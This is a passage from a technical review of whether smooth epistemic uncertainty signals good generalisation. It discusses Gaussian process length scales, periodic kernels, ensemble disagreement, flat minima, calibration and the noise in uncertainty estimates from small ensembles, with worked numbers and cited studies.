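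Observations 1.83 apart can't reveal waves that repeat more often than every 3.67 units. Topa and Honkela used this result from signal processing to propose a minimum length scale of about 0.82 times the spacing, or 1.5 here. For two neighbouring noise-free observations, raising the length scale from 0.9 to 1.5 lowers the variance halfway between them from 0.37 to 0.07. Limiting both length scale and noise gave the smallest error in 59% of the five-point datasets, compared with 8% for the unrestricted fit. With 15 points, the figures were 29% and 24%. In small datasets, peaks in the uncertainty may therefore come from the fitting procedure even when the underlying function is smooth.

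The opposite error is worse for safety. In the last row of the table, where both labels are 1, the marginal likelihood keeps growing with the length scale, from 0.967 at 10 to 9.65 at 100. The best length scale is therefore infinite, which makes the variance zero at every input. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (Karvonen and Oates, 2022) proves that this happens whenever noise-free labels all differ from the prior mean by the same constant. The proof is mainly for Matérn kernels, a popular family that includes rougher functions. Karvonen and Oates remark that it is unreasonable to claim infinite precision from a finite dataset, which could be as small as two observations.

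Constant labels do occur in practice. Karvonen and Oates mention that engineers model the difference between two computer simulations, which may well be constant, and that a search for an optimum may start on a flat part of the function. Nearly constant labels are almost as bad. With the labels 1 and 1.01, the best length scale is about 100, and the standard deviation at x = 3 is only 0.0004.

Estimating the prior mean or the overall size of the variance from the data doesn't solve the problem, and neither does one form of cross-validation. Assuming some label noise makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes in the labels, but in numerical tests the best length scale was still infinite when the assumed noise was large enough. A prior on the length scale keeps it finite, but the result then depends on that prior.

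### Even uncertainty that means nothing

As Rosca and colleagues remark, a constant function is very smooth but not very useful. Uncertainty can also be smooth even if a model has learned nothing. A classifier that always gives two classes 50% each has the same total uncertainty at every input, and a single network has an epistemic uncertainty of exactly zero everywhere.

Trained networks produce less obvious cases, such as the open-ended regions of constant uncertainty on Ulmer and Cinà's maps. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that within one of the flat-sided regions of a ReLU network, moving parallel to the decision boundary doesn't change the prediction. The uncertainty there is smooth because of the network's geometry.

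Flat disagreement among an ensemble's members may also reflect how long they trained rather than how well they generalise. In Young's hidden-bit experiment, disagreement shrank almost to zero at an input whose label was unpredictable. Young describes practical ensembles, with their limited training time and early stopping, as lying somewhere between that case and one in which disagreement is noise left over from random initialisation.

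Regularisation can also introduce bias, which Jiménez and colleagues show can substantially distort uncertainty estimates even when the model could represent the true function. Networks that share such a bias can agree on wrong predictions, as they did on the oscillating curve.

### Peaks that belong there

A model that has learned a rule with a sharp boundary should be uncertain near that boundary. Suppose the label is 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. There are observations at every 0.1 from 0 to 1, and the label switches between 0.3 and 0.4. A model that assumes exactly one switch, with every position equally likely, has no epistemic uncertainty at 0.2 or 0.5, but has the two-class maximum of 0.693 nats at 0.35. With 1,001 evenly spaced observations, the peak is just as high but only 0.001 wide, even though the model generalises almost perfectly. A model whose uncertainty varied more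 smoothly would have to be less certain at inputs where the answer is clear.

Many learning methods assume that such edges are rare. *The Randomness of Input Data Spaces is an A Priori Predictor* (2021) describes this smoothness prior as the assumption that neighbouring inputs have similar properties that do not change abruptly, and notes that kernel methods therefore have trouble with functions of low smoothness. An extreme example is the function that checks whether a row of bits contains an even number of ones, because flipping any bit changes the answer. A squared-exponential kernel would need a very short length scale to fit this function and would be uncertain about almost every new row, whereas a model that had found the counting rule would be equally certain about all of them. The argument holds up well in this case, since uncertainty that is the same across rows shows that the model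 has found the rule, even though the function is as jagged as possible.

A gap in the training data can also hide unexpected changes in the function. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example of a cubic curve with unexpected disturbances in such a gap. Low uncertainty in the gap would suit a plain cubic, but it is a mistake when the disturbances are there. The paper notes that good uncertainty for one task may be bad for another with the same training data.

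*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) distinguishes gaps within the training data from regions outside it. In a gap between x = 4 and x = 6, the curve has to pass through the points at both ends, so the uncertainty peaks in the middle but stays bounded. Beyond the last observation, there are no further points to constrain the curve, and the uncertainty may soon cover the whole range of possible outputs. A rise in uncertainty there is usually a desirable warning, so a lack of peaks counts in a model's favour only within gaps. Few images lie directly between others, so it is often unclear which case applies to them.

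### Better predictions, weaker warnings

The Gaussian process with length scale 1 was smooth where it had data and uncertain elsewhere. Both properties are desirable, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that they can conflict, because knowledge that improves predictions often applies to unfamiliar inputs too.

They fitted two Gaussian processes to data from a periodic function, one with a squared-exponential kernel and the other with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic model had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), though the spreads around these figures overlap. Its log marginal likelihood was higher by about 4, so it made the training labels about 58 times as probable. But its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were.

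With the kernel exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′))), which has a period of 1, a single noise-free observation at x = 0 leaves a variance of 0.98 at x = 0.5 and exactly zero at x = 1,000. Once the observations cover one full period, the variance is low on the whole line. By the smoothness argument, this is a sign of good generalisation, and that is correct if the function really is periodic. But the model is useless for detecting novel inputs, because its variance is low even far from the observations.

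D'Angelo and Henning support the point with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on a model's error on new data from the same source. The bound gets tighter as the sum of two terms falls, where the first is the error on the training data and the second measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 hypotheses and the data single out one. The second term is then ln 1,000, or 6.9. If prior knowledge had already cut the list to ten, it would be ln 10, or 2.3. A shorter list gives a better guarantee if it contains a good hypothesis, but it also leaves fewer hypotheses that could disagree about an unfamiliar input.

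The experiment is a toy problem in which the researchers knew the right rule in advance, so it shows that the conflict is possible but not how often it matters. The conflict can also be partly avoided by letting the assumption of periodicity weaken with distance. Multiplying the periodic kernel by a squared-exponential one with length scale 10 gives a variance of 0.01 at x = 1, 0.63 at x = 10 and nearly 1 at x = 30, so high variance again marks distant inputs as unfamiliar. However, this makes predictions less accurate if the function is truly periodic. Its values at x = 0 and x = 10 would then be equal, but the model's prediction at x = 10 is only 61% of the value it observed at x = 0.

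Someone must also decide how quickly the knowledge should fade, and the training data are little help in deciding this for regions they don't cover. D'Angelo and Henning raise a similar difficulty with methods that give a neural network a chosen prior over functions. Those methods enforce the prior only on inputs the user specifies beforehand, which the researchers compare to training on examples of unfamiliar data.

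## Does the evidence link smooth uncertainty to good generalisation?

Nobody seems to have tested the smoothness argument directly. A direct test would involve training many models that fit the same data equally well, measuring how sharply each model's epistemic uncertainty changes between neighbouring inputs, and checking whether the models with smoother uncertainty make fewer errors on new data. The models would also need the same average uncertainty, because otherwise differences in that average could explain the result. The available evidence is indirect and concerns the smoothness of predictions, the curvature of the loss over the weights, and the average level of uncertainty during training.

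*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) comes closest to a direct test, and it gives a counterexample. The data were 100 evenly spaced points from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.75, with the first 50 used for training. A Gaussian process with a constant mean predicted the rest reasonably and seemed well calibrated. A second one, whose mean was a small neural network, overfitted the training points and made wrong but very confident predictions beyond them. The network probably fitted the labels so closely that little variation was left for the Gaussian process to explain, which would keep the variance low. Both models were tuned by maximising the marginal likelihood, so using the labels to choose the prior did not prevent the second model's failure. However, the failure occurred beyond the last training point, where a lack of peaks in uncertainty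 shouldn't count in a model's favour anyway.

### Networks with smoother predictions

In *The Smooth Output Assumption*, Sa-Couto, Ramos and Wichert (2022) tested whether networks with smoother outputs generalise better. They measured output sharpness, which is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For example, if making a pixel 0.01 brighter raises an output by 0.05, the derivative of that output with respect to that pixel is 5.

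They trained 36 networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, and tested them on the other 59,000. The networks had one to six hidden layers and roughly 1,000 to 14,000 parameters. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.901 with test accuracy, compared with −0.390 for the size of the weights, which regularisation usually targets. With ReLU units, the correlation for sharpness was −0.756. In networks trained to minimise squared error, sharpness had a correlation of 0.831 with test error.

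These correlations are strong, but the deeper networks were also smoother, so some other advantage of depth could explain part of the effect. A separate test used 57 linear models on fixed random features, so depth did not vary, and the correlation with accuracy was even stronger, at −0.995. The size of the random starting weights varied enormously between these models. Training leaves some of that randomness in place, so larger starting weights give steeper outputs and more error on new inputs. They would also make the members of an ensemble disagree more, as in Young's linear example, so steep predictions, errors and disagreement would all have the same cause here.

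Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found a similar pattern in larger networks. They measured how steeply the outputs change around the training images in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers of increasing size. The steepness rose until the networks were just large enough to fit every training label, then fell as they grew further. Test error peaked at about the same size. This fits Rosca and colleagues' suggestion that smoothness explains double descent.

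Correlations like these don't show that smoothness itself helps. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) changed smoothness deliberately by penalising networks when the margin changed steeply with the input. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The table shows test results for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates.

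| Optimiser | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Calibration error, no penalty | Calibration error, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.8% | 0.081 | 0.053 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.3% | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.0% | 0.065 | 0.046 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 84.1% | 0.020 | 0.016 |

The penalty lowered calibration error with all four optimisers and raised accuracy with three, though for Muon and SAM the ranges of calibration error with and without the penalty overlap. This is stronger evidence that smooth predictions help than a correlation would be. But each model was a single network, so the experiment did not measure epistemic uncertainty.

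### From smooth predictions to smooth disagreement

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) offers a link between the two. It bounds how far the variance across networks with different random seeds can rise from one input to another. A simpler and tighter bound follows from the same kind of assumption. If no network's output changes by more than C per unit of distance, then

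*rise in standard deviation across the networks ≤ C × distance between the inputs*

Suppose C is 2 and the networks agree exactly at a training input. At an input 0.1 away, their standard deviation is at most 0.2, so their variance is at most 0.04. The paper's version of this bound allows a variance of up to 0.24. Smooth networks therefore cannot produce a tall, narrow peak of disagreement. The earlier Gaussian process with a flat average prediction had such peaks only because the individual functions being averaged oscillate.

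Smooth predictions lead to smooth uncertainty, but smooth uncertainty does not show that predictions are smooth, because networks that have all learned the same jagged function don't disagree at all. And if smooth predictions explain why smooth uncertainty accompanies good generalisation, one could learn as much from the slopes of a single network's outputs, without an ensemble. In large networks, C can also be so big that the bound permits almost any peak in uncertainty.

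### Flat minima and calibration

Research on flat minima concerns smoothness over the weights instead. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks took much longer to generalise when training steered them away from flat solutions. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) raises the usual objection that common measures of flatness change when someone rescales the weights without changing the function, as in the earlier example of u × v × x.

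*Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) proposes a measure that largely avoids this problem. It sums h/(h + λ) over directions in weight space, where h is the curvature in each direction and λ is the strength of weight decay. The total is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. In the earlier example, the two equivalent minima had curvatures of 4 and about 200. With λ = 0.01, they score 0.998 and 1.000, so a fifty-fold difference in sharpness barely changes the score.

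Shoham and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model and under some further conditions, this score determines the expected gap between training and test loss when the dataset is large. For other models, the gap also depends on the ratio of the squared errors to the model's predicted variance. With two classes and a confidence of 99%, the predicted variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. On a correctly classified training example, the squared error is 0.0001, so the ratio is 0.01. On a misclassified test example, the squared error is 0.98, so the ratio is 99. An overfitted network can therefore be confident and accurate on its training data but make confident mistakes elsewhere, and the gap cannot be determined from the training data alone.

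Morosini and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its calibration error and the loss's largest curvature throughout training. On training images, the two rose and fell together for all five optimisers they tried, with average correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. On test images, the correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for gradient descent, SGD and SAM, but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon.

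Their explanation is that both quantities depend on the margins. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, its calibration error on those images is close to the average of e^(−margin), up to a factor that depends on the number of classes. The curvature is at most a multiple of the same average, provided the outputs aren't too sensitive to the weights. With two classes and a margin of 5 on every image, the accuracy is 100% and the confidence is 99.3%, so the calibration error is 0.007. Larger margins reduce both the calibration error and the limit on curvature, so the two can fall together even if flatness doesn't cause good calibration.

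The comparison of optimisers supports this reading. SAM, which seeks flat minima, kept curvature lower than ordinary training did, but its calibration error on training images peaked at a similar level. Muon reached near-zero calibration error on training images without staying in flat regions, but it was severely overconfident on test images. Calibration concerns total predictive uncertainty, so these results don't show how epistemic uncertainty behaves at a flat minimum.

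### Do flat minima allow more epistemic uncertainty?

Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, argue that they do. At a flat minimum, many settings of the weights fit the data almost equally well, so the posterior can spread out. For a single weight, their approximation is

*posterior variance of the weight ≈ 1 / (curvature + prior precision)*

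where the prior precision is one divided by the prior variance. With a prior precision of 1, the variance is 0.01 if the curvature is 100 and 0.5 if the curvature is 1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that sharp minima force the posterior into overconfidence, whereas flat minima leave room for justified doubt.

If they are right and flat minima also generalise better, the better model will often be the more uncertain one, and choosing the model with the lowest uncertainty will often mean choosing the worse one. The smoothness argument could still hold, because uncertainty can be higher and still smooth, but low uncertainty would no longer be a good sign in itself.

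The argument for this link is informal and does not rest on a measurement. Zhou and colleagues trained an image-segmentation model on altered images, which they expect to lead to flatter minima. After this training, withholding the model's most uncertain predictions worked better on 19 of 23 unfamiliar datasets. This result is useful, but training on altered images could have helped for reasons unrelated to flatness.

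The sketch also assumes that a wider spread of weights means a wider spread of outputs, which is not always true. Suppose a model computes a × w × x, where a is fixed and the weight w has a standard Gaussian prior. With one observation at x = 1 and noise of variance 1, the curvature is a².

| a | Curvature | Variance of the weight | Variance of the output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
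| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model with the sharper minimum has far less uncertainty in its weight but more in its output, because its output is ten times as sensitive to the weight. Flatness alone therefore doesn't determine how uncertain the predictions are.

### Uncertainty over the course of training

The chest X-ray study in the previous section, *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, compared average epistemic uncertainty with generalisation more directly. The researchers trained ten classifiers on datasets ranging from about 138 to 137,593 images. Every five passes through the training data, they measured the Monte Carlo dropout spread on the same 34,860 validation images, using 30 dropout passes per image.

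At every training set size, the spread fell and later rose, and the validation loss followed almost the same curve. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the overfitting showed in the spread but not in the training loss. More training images also lowered the spread at every stage. Within one kind of network, low average uncertainty therefore went with good generalisation. But this was an average over all the images, and a model with a few tall peaks of uncertainty could have the same average as one with a moderate, even level.

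*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* studies transformers trained to work out an arithmetic rule from examples in the input. Each rule gave the remainder when ax + by was divided by a fixed number, and the networks never saw a and b. Epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information, peaked before accuracy became high, then fell sharply as the network generalised. Only networks trained on 256 or 512 rules did well on new rules, and their epistemic uncertainty was much lower than that of networks trained on fewer.

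The paper's simplified model, in which uncertainty peaks when half the predictions are right, helps to interpret this. At the peak, the excess loss is still about nine times as large as at 95% accuracy. The uncertainty is equally low when 5% of the predictions are right and when 95% are, so a single low reading is ambiguous unless one knows whether the peak has passed. (The simplified model calculates uncertainty from the loss itself, so the agreement between them there is not independent evidence.)

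More information can also temporarily raise uncertainty. As the researchers increased the number of examples in a trained network's input from one to 32, the network's accuracy rose steadily, but its epistemic uncertainty rose and then fell.

*Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations* (Fonea, Peles and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar peak as training data is added. The researchers trained around 500 ensembles on different numbers of examples. Each ensemble had 25 networks that predicted the forces on sodium atoms. Disagreement between the networks jumped where the error began to fall and declined once the error had settled. The researchers suggest that some networks improve before others. For example, networks that agree before and after the transition might split during it, with half predicting 0 and half predicting 1, which gives a standard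 deviation of 0.5. A peak during learning can therefore mean that the networks are starting to generalise, whereas in the smoothness argument, a peak between neighbouring inputs is a sign that they have not generalised.

### False peaks and hidden ones

Anyone who looks for peaks over inputs has to estimate the uncertainty at each input from a limited number of networks. If the members' predictions at an input follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance estimated from M members has a relative standard error of

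*√(2 / (M − 1))*

The last column of the table gives the chance that the estimate is more than twice the true variance.

| Members | Relative standard error | Chance of more than double |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 9% |
| 10 | 47% | 4% |
| 25 | 29% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 20% | under 0.01% |

With an ensemble of five, the usual size, the estimated variance will show peaks and dips even if the true variance is the same everywhere. Out of 100 widely separated inputs, about nine will appear to have more than twice the true variance, and another nine less than a quarter of it.

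These false peaks can be hard to recognise. The same five networks predict at neighbouring inputs, and each network's output usually changes gradually, so a chance disagreement appears as a smooth bump rather than jagged noise. One check is to train a second ensemble from new random starts, because a real peak should reappear at the same inputs and a false one usually won't.

A single bad network can raise the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions more than the Gaussian formula suggests. In the experiment by Fonea and colleagues, two peaks, at 595 and 685 training examples, occurred because one network out of 25 had not converged. If 24 networks predict 0 and one predicts 1, the standard deviation is 0.20, about 40% of what an even split would give.

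Such noise is hard to detect from average scores. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of samples used for their uncertainty maps from 1 to 100, their average scores across 23 datasets barely changed.

Averaging over neighbouring inputs reduces the noise but can hide real peaks. If the variance is 1 in a gap of width 0.1 and zero around it, its average over a window of width 1 is only 0.1. Fonea and colleagues faced this problem when they applied networks trained on the interior of aluminium to a slab with exposed surfaces. Uncertainty rose for the atoms on both surfaces, whose surroundings were absent from the training data. To see which atoms were affected, they switched from averaging over the atoms to averaging each atom's values over 15 successive snapshots.

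Some peaks reflect only the size of the predicted quantity. Forces between atoms are larger at high temperatures, and networks disagree about them more. Networks trained on sodium at 2,000 kelvin disagreed less on unfamiliar data at 300 kelvin (0.005) than on familiar data (0.007). When Fonea and colleagues divided the disagreement by the size of the predicted forces, it was larger on the unfamiliar data (0.167) than on the familiar data (0.073). Whether uncertainty looks smooth across inputs can therefore depend on whether the measure is absolute or relative.
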